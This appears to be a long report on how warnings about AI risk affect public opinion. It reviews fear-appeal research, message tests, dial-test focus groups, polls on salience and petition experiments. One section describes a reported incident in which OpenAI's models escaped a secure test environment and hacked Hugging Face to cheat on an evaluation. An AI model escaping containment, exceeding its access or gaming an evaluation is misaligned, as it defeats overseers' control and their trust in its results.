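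Klein and colleagues failed to replicate the mortality salience effect, but they don't conclude that it is imaginary. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when American students may have felt differently about patriotic essays. At least one of the original researchers had said they would not have run the study at that time. Other attempts have also failed. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled their own failed replications and found effects that were not significantly different from zero. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, report failures in a Norwegian laboratory with 101 people and online with 784 Americans.

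The older literature looks impressive mainly because it is large. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. It concluded that some probably detected real effects, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. The average study had only about 28 people in each group, and the paper recommends about 200.

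Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blog post on the same data, is much harsher. It argues that researchers published the results that supported the theory and left out those that didn't. After correcting for this, it could neither rule out nor show that almost all the positive results were false. About 15 results were too strong to be chance, but the post points out that errors or manipulated data can also produce such results.

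One part of the theory has replicated well. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had more than 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some of them then filled in the missing letters of words such as "coff_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". People who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the task immediately.

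That result makes it more plausible that an extinction warning leaves people thinking about death, but Rife and colleagues didn't test whether such people reject what they have read. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that people dismiss these messages at once. Researchers had assumed that people suppress thoughts of death immediately and that the thoughts return later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that the new result was the opposite, with death most on people's minds at the start.

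Tannenbaum and colleagues provide a more direct test, since 89 of their 248 samples received messages that mentioned death. Based on terror management theory, they expected that mentioning death would make some kinds of message more effective and others less effective, but they found no clear support for this. Messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 on the day people saw them, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't.

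Tannenbaum and colleagues apply a strict standard and don't count that gap as a real difference, because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. Comparing the two averages directly gives a p-value of about 0.02, though one such result is unsurprising among so many comparisons. Even if the gap is real, the messages that mentioned death still moved people in the intended direction. They also had larger effects in the 19 samples that researchers questioned at least a day later, which would be odd if people had dismissed the messages.

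In these comparisons, the average effect was negative only for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as a tan. That average, from 18 samples, was −0.11, too close to zero to count as a backfire. If the pattern is real, extinction warnings may be least persuasive to AI researchers, who, unlike most people, would have to give up work they are proud of.

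Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right that extinction is a weak theme for a campaign, and it did worst in their message test. But fear of death is only one possible reason. People may also find the scenario far-fetched or see nothing they can do about it. The researchers also cite the low number of internet searches for "AI extinction" up to 2025, but Jacob Coxon's post later drew a huge audience, so large numbers of people don't simply avoid the subject.

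### Three articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested fear and hope in messages about AI for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

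The fear article raised risk perception the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Among people who read the fear article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were the same size, about 27 people chose 7 after reading the fear article, compared with about six in the control group, a difference too large to be chance.

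The fear article might have raised readers' perception of risk further if they had found it as credible as the other articles. Their doubts worked against the effect of the fear it caused.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, who were also more likely to think that regulation would work and found the article more credible. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a tenth or even a fifth of a standard deviation.

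Fear was linked most strongly to support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers were more likely to support a pause if they felt more afraid, and less likely if they felt more hopeful. The finding about hope makes sense, because someone who has just read that experts are making progress on safety has less reason to want development to stop. A speaker who wants a pause may therefore need a different message from one who wants a regulator.

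The fear and hope articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI's risks in the next six months. If the fear article had made its readers avoid the subject, they should have become less willing to do either. But Roniger measured what people intended to do, not whether they did it.

The results on emotions are less certain than the comparisons between articles. Roniger randomised which article people read, but not how frightened or hopeful they felt. People who already wanted a pause may have been the ones who found the article frightening, in which case their fear didn't cause their support.

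The study also used only one article for each emotion. Roniger wrote all three to keep them similar, but acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion. A fear article with better arguments or a more credible tone might have changed the order of the results. A stronger design would use several articles for each emotion, so that the quirks of any one mattered less.

Roniger also urges caution because this was her first study of the kind and she had one summer to complete it. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing a statistical analysis, so some of the smaller findings could be false positives. The rise in risk perception is the least likely to be a false positive, since it appeared on every measure of existential risk she used.

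### Frightening messages about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking or skin cancer does, because the worst effects lie in the future, one person's actions make almost no difference, and people's views often follow their politics.

The best-known evidence that frightening climate messages backfire comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They argued that disaster stories threaten the belief that the world is fair, because climate change will harm children and others who did nothing to cause it. People can protect that belief by doubting the science. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended by describing either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a fair world became more sceptical about global warming after the frightening ending, but not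 after the hopeful one.

In a second experiment, Feinberg and Willer had 45 people unscramble sentences and then watch frightening climate videos. Those whose sentences encouraged the idea that the world is fair ended up more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

Both samples are small, especially the second, and the second experiment used a type of subtle prompt that has often failed to replicate. The explanation is still worth taking seriously for AI, because a story in which a few companies cause the death of every child on Earth is extremely unfair. The first experiment also fits Witte's model, since readers of the hopeful ending learned that something could be done.

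Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reached a similar conclusion in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), a study of how British participants reacted to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but also tended to leave people feeling unable to do anything about it. Participants felt more engaged by less threatening images connected to their everyday lives. The study is useful evidence of how people experience such images, but weaker evidence of how the images affect behaviour, because it relies largely on people's own accounts of their reactions.

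In the far larger 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the gloomy message increased sharing but seemed to reduce tree planting. Of the approaches tested, making climate change feel closer to people's own lives increased belief the most, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most.

Sharing a post takes seconds and lets people pass on their alarm, so they could be doing it to deal with their fear as much as with the danger. Coxon's warning could therefore have become popular even if most of the people who shared it did very little else.

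In the tree-planting study, participants had an immediate way to help, but the gloomy message didn't make them do more. This counts against the idea that fear plus something to do is enough to make people act. Besides fatigue, the reason may be that they thought a few trees would make no difference to the climate. In that case they had self-efficacy, since anybody could do the task, but little response efficacy.

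### What may be different about AI

A frightening message usually doesn't make people's stated views worse, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found this across many topics, and Roniger's fear article raised both risk perception and support for regulation. Feinberg and Willer's experiments suggest that some listeners may still react badly.

It is less certain how much an efficacy statement would help. Smokers already know that people can quit, so they have a remedy in mind even when a health warning doesn't mention one. Most people have no such experience with AI, so an AI warning without a remedy might do worse than the average of 0.21 for messages of that kind, and explaining the remedy might make a bigger difference.

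But the remedies are also harder to believe in. Someone who puts on sunscreen benefits personally, whereas someone who writes to a politician about AI needs many other people to do the same, then a government to act, and probably rival countries to agree. People can doubt any of these steps. A useful efficacy statement would have to tell people that writing a letter is easy, explain how a ban or a regulator could work, and perhaps give examples of countries controlling other dangerous technologies.

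Campaigners have differed in how much they encourage the belief that something can be done. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement implied that the risk could be reduced but didn't say how. The 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for a ban, and anyone could sign it. Fear appeals have been better at encouraging one-time actions like signing than repeated ones. People need little confidence in their own abilities to sign, but they may still doubt that a ban would hold.

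A claim that something can be done also has to be true. Evan Hubinger told the public that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so he could not honestly say that his field's methods work, as a doctor can say of sunscreen. He could still say that governments are able to slow AI development. For speakers who think the technical problem is unsolved, the most credible reason for hope may be political.

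## Why a warning seems plausible or far-fetched

Some people reject a warning about extinction because they don't believe it, and others because they think something else matters more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives an idea of how common each reaction was in 2023. The organisation showed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to 1,101 American members of Prolific and asked them to explain why they agreed or disagreed. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed.

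### Reasons for rejecting the extinction statement

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
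| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI lacks the capacity to do harm | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

One explanation could contain several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

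Many of the people who gave the most common reason for rejecting the statement objected to its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and they didn't necessarily think AI is safe. Rethink Priorities points out that "alongside" could mean that AI is as urgent as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list. Someone who reads it the first way could reject the statement and still want governments to reduce the risk. The comparison may therefore persuade some people and put off others, and only an experiment that tests the statement with and without it could show which effect is larger.

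Some of those who ruled out extinction worried about other harms. One thought governments using AI on their own citizens were a greater danger to people than a rogue AI. A warning about severe harm might have persuaded that person where the word "extinction" did not.

Among respondents younger than the median age of 30, 43.3% said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older respondents, a group that included people in their early thirties. Many of these answers mentioned climate change or social causes. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance, but the researchers hadn't predicted it and recommend checking it in a bigger sample. Older respondents were more likely to say that AI wouldn't cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), though that difference was only barely statistically significant.

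Several people who expected AI to stay under control thought a program can only do what somebody programmed it to do. One argued that companies must have full control because their systems already filter out illegal or sexual content. Another asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer, a suggestion Marvin Minsky answered in 1970. These are beliefs about how AI works, so evidence could in principle change them, unlike a judgement that climate change deserves more money.

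But correcting a mistaken belief might not change anyone's mind about the statement. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people may think of a reason only when asked for one, or may have several other reasons. The answers are also from 2023 and may be out of date. One respondent dismissed the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, kept getting text messages wrong.

### Telling people that the danger is close

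Many people who said "not yet" seemed to think this settled the matter. They would be right only if AI won't become dangerous soon, or there will be enough time to respond once it does. A campaigner could challenge the first assumption by giving an early date for the danger.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested early and late dates for a milder threat, job loss, in a study whose abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given a text also read that such AI could replace people in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

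Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found them more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

When the forecasts were considered separately, only the 2060 one raised worry by a statistically significant amount, according to the UC Merced press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more credible than a date two years away. Roniger's readers likewise found her fear article less credible than her more hopeful ones. However, the result doesn't show that a distant date raises worry more than a near one, because two groups can give almost the same answers and only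 one pass the threshold for significance. According to the same press release, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract.

The experiment concerned jobs, and people might react differently to a date for extinction. Menon and Zhang also didn't test how much readers trusted the experts behind the forecast. Still, the study offers little support for naming an early year to overcome the "not yet" objection. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining instead that preparations have to begin long before the danger arrives. A listener who expects powerful AI in 2060 could accept that argument because it doesn't depend on a particular date.

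### Warnings from company heads and a real incident

A dial test shows how listeners react to a message while they are hearing it. Each member of a group holds a dial and turns it up when they like or believe what they hear, and down when they don't. A computer averages the settings from moment to moment, so researchers can see which sentences raised or lowered the group's ratings. Participants usually explain their reactions in a discussion afterward.

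The American research firm Engagious used this method to test messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026.

In the July script, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious gives no reason for the difference. Low trust in the heads of AI companies may explain the conservatives' reaction, but not why liberals were more receptive.

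For August, Engagious replaced the three men with a simple account of a real event. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among both conservatives and liberals, who no longer dismissed the later risks in the script as implausible scaremongering.

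It is hard to keep believing some of the objections from 2023, such as that AI only does what people tell it to do or that companies can control it completely, after hearing that a company's own models broke out of a test. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, since defeating all of humanity is far harder than hacking a company. Listeners who inferred a risk of extinction directly from the escape may have been more persuaded than they should have been.

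The dial tests are also weak evidence of how much the incident mattered. Such groups are small, and Engagious published no scores or group sizes, so nobody else can judge how large "sizable" was or whether chance could explain it. There was no control group. The firm also made other changes when it added the incident to the script between rounds. It dropped the company heads, replaced an argument about AI making people "dumber" and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these other changes could have made the August script more believable. News coverage is a less likely explanation, because most of the August participants hadn't heard about the escape beforehand.

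Researchers could separate the effects by randomly assigning people to one of four scripts that differ only in whether they include the company heads, the incident, both or neither. The version with both would be especially useful, because a warning from Altman might sound quite different after people hear what his own company's models had done.

Other evidence on messengers is limited. In a preregistered experiment on messages about AI and the environment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) found that it made minimal difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Neither messenger sells AI, so the result may not apply to the head of an AI company.

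Both rounds of dial tests took place before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. An employee who gives up shares to speak may be more believable than a chief executive who stays, but Engagious tested only chief executives.

### The order of topics and the choice of words

Engagious recommends a script that takes up its topics in this order:

1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
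2. Emerging problems, illustrated by the escape of OpenAI's models.
3. Future problems, beginning with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and ending with AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Government measures, such as federal safety testing, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis.

The idea is that speakers earn enough trust to raise stranger problems by beginning with ones that listeners already recognise. The firm had most of this plan from the start and added the real incident after the July script failed to make catastrophe plausible. It calls the sequence its most important finding but reports no comparison with a script that put the same topics in another order, so a speaker who began with the escape and went on to jobs might have done just as well.

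The sequence would also avoid asking listeners to rank AI against nuclear war, a comparison that annoyed many of the people who rejected the 2023 statement. It places immediate harms and catastrophe in one story, so listeners don't have to choose between them. These are good reasons to expect the sequence to work, but they don't show that it does.

Small changes in wording seem to have mattered too. In July, the claim that AI is making people dumber did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about its effect on children's education and development. The August script instead called AI dehumanising, which scored much better, slightly more so with liberals. This is possibly because listeners can check the first claim against their own experience and take it as an insult, while "dehumanising" is vague enough that each listener can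 think of an example. This comparison, too, is between two rounds with different scripts.

Listeners also doubted the hopeful claims in a "techno-optimistic" script that Engagious tested as the opposing case. Many didn't believe that AI would bring miraculous improvements in health, food production and the economy, solve its own energy problem or serve children as an "infinitely patient tutor". An AI company's advertisers might have written a stronger script, but they would still have to persuade a wary public. In a January 2026 survey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36% of US voters chose "a big threat" as the description closest to their view of AI, 35% chose "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting".

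In July, participants supported the proposed government measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, so a speaker who wants only these measures may not need to convince anyone that extinction is plausible. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

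### Science fiction as help and hindrance

After hearing about the escape, participants in the August groups mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this may be because the script had acknowledged the "Hollywood" side of AI risk, which gave people a familiar point of reference. Participants evidently took the danger seriously anyway, though it isn't clear that the films helped.

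Campaigners have often found science fiction films a nuisance. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the Future of Life Institute, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Critics use the same film to mock the worry. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided people concerned about AI safety into those whose concerns about biased content might be addressed and those who "saw Terminator too many times". Trump's remark about robots marching into cities works in a similar way.

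Open dismissal of this kind seems less common among the public. Only about ten of the 342 people who rejected the extinction statement mentioned science fiction. The researchers counted only what people wrote, so films could have influenced others who didn't mention them.

Interviews show in more detail how people use these stories. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed half before ChatGPT came out and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

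Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used a title as shorthand for an entire future, as in "Like the Matrix!" Even people who had never seen the films knew the plots from jokes and conversation. Participants described bad futures vividly and in detail, but their descriptions of good ones were mostly short and close to the present, with smart homes and dishwashing robots. Speakers therefore have to supply more detail when they describe a good future than when they describe an AI takeover, which listeners can already picture.

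One student described a bad future in which robots do everything and people are no longer useful, and compared it to *WALL-E*, an animated film in which humans live as pampered passengers on a spaceship run by machines. Someone who wants to explain this kind of comfortable dependence could start with the film, although it ends more happily than most accounts of gradual disempowerment.

The same familiarity makes the danger easy to dismiss. Most of the students thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only six called them entirely unrealistic, and only two called them highly realistic. The students typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns just because they resemble a film plot. That is plausible, but interviews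 with students in one city can't show how often it happens.

Experiments have found that science fiction has little effect on people in general. On the website Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe one published in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when asked about the weapons. Neither this reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

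The exception was a small group who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first. This suggests that a passing reference to *Terminator* affects only people who know the genre well. But results for a small subgroup are less reliable than those for a full sample, and opposing a weapon is different from fearing that AI will escape control.

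Film images may have more effect when the accompanying text conveys a similar message. In the experiment described in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, menacing film images made no difference by themselves. But Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing images with a "Pandora's box" text and highest among those who saw friendly robots with a text about social progress.

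Brewer and colleagues also surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% named something from science fiction, most often *Terminator*. They were neither more nor less supportive of AI than others after the researchers adjusted for differences such as education and politics. Watching a lot of science fiction didn't by itself predict a change in support. Frequent viewers tended to become more favourable if they also followed technology news, which was mostly positive at the time, and less favourable if they often talked about technology. These associations were small, and people who watch science fiction differ from those who don't in ways that a survey can't fully measure.

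Films may also matter less as people get to know real AI systems. The students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed after ChatGPT came out relied more on their own experience and less on science fiction. Some thought the old plots were less far-fetched now that a machine could talk so fluently, while others had used ChatGPT enough to decide that the films were exaggerating.

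## From concern to political support and action

People can find a warning about AI believable and still do nothing about it. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organisers called it the largest AI safety protest ever, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* on the blog SmarterArticles (2026). In a Quinnipiac University Poll seven months later, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

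### Why concern may not lead to action

Much of the gap between concern and action comes from low salience. People can be concerned about any number of issues, but acting on one takes time, money or a vote that could go to something else. A voter who worries about AI but worries more about rent may choose the candidate with the better housing plan even if that candidate opposes rules for AI. Her concern about AI then won't affect the election.

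Politicians have little reason to act on a concern that doesn't decide votes. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials largely determine policy. In Punchbowl News' spring 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, only 6% put AI and data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

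The extinction warnings of September 2026 didn't turn AI into a leading issue. On 10–12 October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%, followed by presidential leadership with 14% and the economy with 12%. AI had no category of its own and "other" made up only 2%, so very few people could have named AI, unless YouGov counted some answers about AI and jobs under the economy.

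Polls closer to the election had similar results. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for everything else.

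More people name AI as a priority when they can choose as many priorities as they like. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about four in ten registered voters in an AP-NORC poll of 8–12 October wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. Far more wanted the same for lowering the cost of living (eight in ten) and ending the war (seven in ten). Investigating the Trump administration drew about the same support as AI regulation, although it was much more prominent in the campaign. Many voters therefore want AI regulation, but few rank it first.

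Like the September polls on concern, these can't show how much effect the warnings had. SmarterArticles concludes that the warnings produced no public response, but two of its main pieces of evidence, the February march and a Gallup survey from March, came months before the warnings.

### How the six-theme message test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners could raise AI's salience by talking about something other than extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

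The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

A smaller version with six messages and three questions shows how the answers become scores. Suppose Maya answers like this:

| Messages shown | Most compelling | Least compelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
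| Jobs, children, weapons, extinction | Jobs | Extinction |
| Jobs, inequality, mental health, extinction | Jobs | Extinction |
| Children, weapons, inequality, mental health | Children | Mental health |

The simplest score is the number of times a message came top minus the number of times it came bottom, all divided by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared twice. The jobs message scores +1, children +0.5, weapons and inequality 0, mental health −0.5 and extinction −1.

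This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because respondents can't call everything very compelling. But the scores are only relative, so some message has to come last even if all of them work. Maya might be ready to sign a petition after reading any of the six messages, while Leo finds all six boring. If they rank the messages in the same order, their answers produce identical scores.

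In the real test, the jobs theme came first and the children theme second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk had the lowest average. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest theme across all demographics.

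### Does the test show that extinction can't mobilise people?

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so large differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance. The test is good evidence that, in October 2025, these three extinction messages appealed to Americans less than the messages about jobs and children did.

The evidence about the themes themselves is weaker. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. There were only three extinction messages, so a single message could have distorted that average too. Short messages may also favour familiar subjects, because readers already know what losing a job means, whereas extinction by AI needs explaining.

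Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. But respondents only picked the messages they found compelling, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone acted afterwards. Their focus groups also give reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore prompt people to retrain instead of campaigning.

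The evidence is stronger for messages about children. These messages scored consistently well, and Trippenbach and colleagues point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which were near zero until the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots in late August 2025. The timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the searches, but searching is at least a small action.

An average score can also hide a message's effect on the people who matter most to a campaign. If an extinction message bores 95 people out of 100 but turns the other five into committed activists, it may achieve more than a message that all 100 find fairly compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that some people are much more likely to act than others. In an earlier survey in five countries, they identified two promising groups: keen users of AI who fear for their own jobs, and older, more affluent people who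 vote, sign petitions and worry about society.

The researchers have a stake in the subject but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the result goes against their own experience. However, their paper argues at length that extinction messages don't work, and people who expect a message to fail may unintentionally write a weaker version of it.

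They hope that campaigns about everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They acknowledge that such a campaign might win only age limits for chatbots. Similarly, governments could respond to a campaign about jobs with retraining or unemployment benefits, which do nothing to keep AI under control.

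### What has changed since the test

The fieldwork took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and almost a year before Jacob Coxon resigned. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond poorly to dangers outside their experience. In their view, the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected opinion on nuclear weapons because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, real incidents could make warnings about AI more effective too. The July escape horrified many participants in the Engagious dial tests.

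AI was a low priority for the public in October 2026, which fits the view that extinction warnings don't mobilise most people. But this doesn't show that other themes would work better, because job losses and harm to children had also been in the news for years without making AI a leading issue.

Worry about jobs has grown since the test. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of US workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. But people also care about control when they don't have to choose between it and jobs. In the AP-NORC poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, the vast majority wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

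The test left out data centres, which have since become one of the most contentious parts of the AI debate. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites another poll that put the figure at 72%, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports large majorities against local data centres among people who voted in November.

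A data centre is a useful subject for a campaign because it is a specific building in a known place, local officials can often refuse permission for it, and residents may link it to their electricity bills and so to the cost of living. In terms of Kim Witte's model of fear appeals, people can easily believe in both the threat and the remedy. But these polls measure whether people oppose data centres, not how much the issue matters to them, and someone who dislikes a planned data centre can still vote on petrol prices.

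### A petition experiment in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring action. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read either nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and described both possibilities.

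Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the other groups differed from this one, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
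| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action but not measurably more willing to sign a petition for it. The groups were large enough for the experiment to detect changes of about three points, so it would probably have detected a rise in willingness to sign as large as the rise in support for government action.

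Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not clearly for the pessimistic one, which most resembles a campaigner's warning. People who have heard that AI will create jobs have less reason to sign, much as hopeful readers in Johanna Roniger's experiment were less likely to support a pause. The balanced statement's effect is more surprising, because it increased demand for intervention but reduced willingness to sign. That reduction came from people who had no clear view of AI beforehand, and hearing that the effects are uncertain may have persuaded them to wait.

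Almost 43% of the whole sample chose a petition they were willing to sign, but only around 3% signed one on the website. Inconvenience may explain part of the gap. The polling company allowed the link to Change.org only at the end of the survey, and signing meant leaving the survey and making a public commitment. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so their experiment measured the statements' effect on willingness to sign but not on signing.

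The people who signed were fairly moderate. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

When 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would become so, though mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

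All three statements were about the economy. An extinction warning might lead more people to sign because the stakes are higher, or fewer because a petition seems useless against such a threat. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that stronger support for a policy means people will work for it.

### Do extreme messages help moderate proposals?

A campaign may benefit from an extreme message even if few people accept it. Researchers call the part of a movement with the most extreme demands or tactics its radical flank. If Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares demand that nobody build superintelligence, a proposal for compulsory safety tests may sound modest by comparison, and a politician who would once have called the tests extreme can support them as a compromise.

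People who hear the most extreme message first may decide that everyone worried about AI is unreasonable, including those who want only safety tests. Opponents can encourage this view by treating the whole movement as one group. When David Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he did not distinguish people who want a ban from people who want audits.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested these two possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants judged a moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied whether another group in the movement had radical aims or used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

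Radical tactics by the other group increased support for the moderate group. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not produce this effect.

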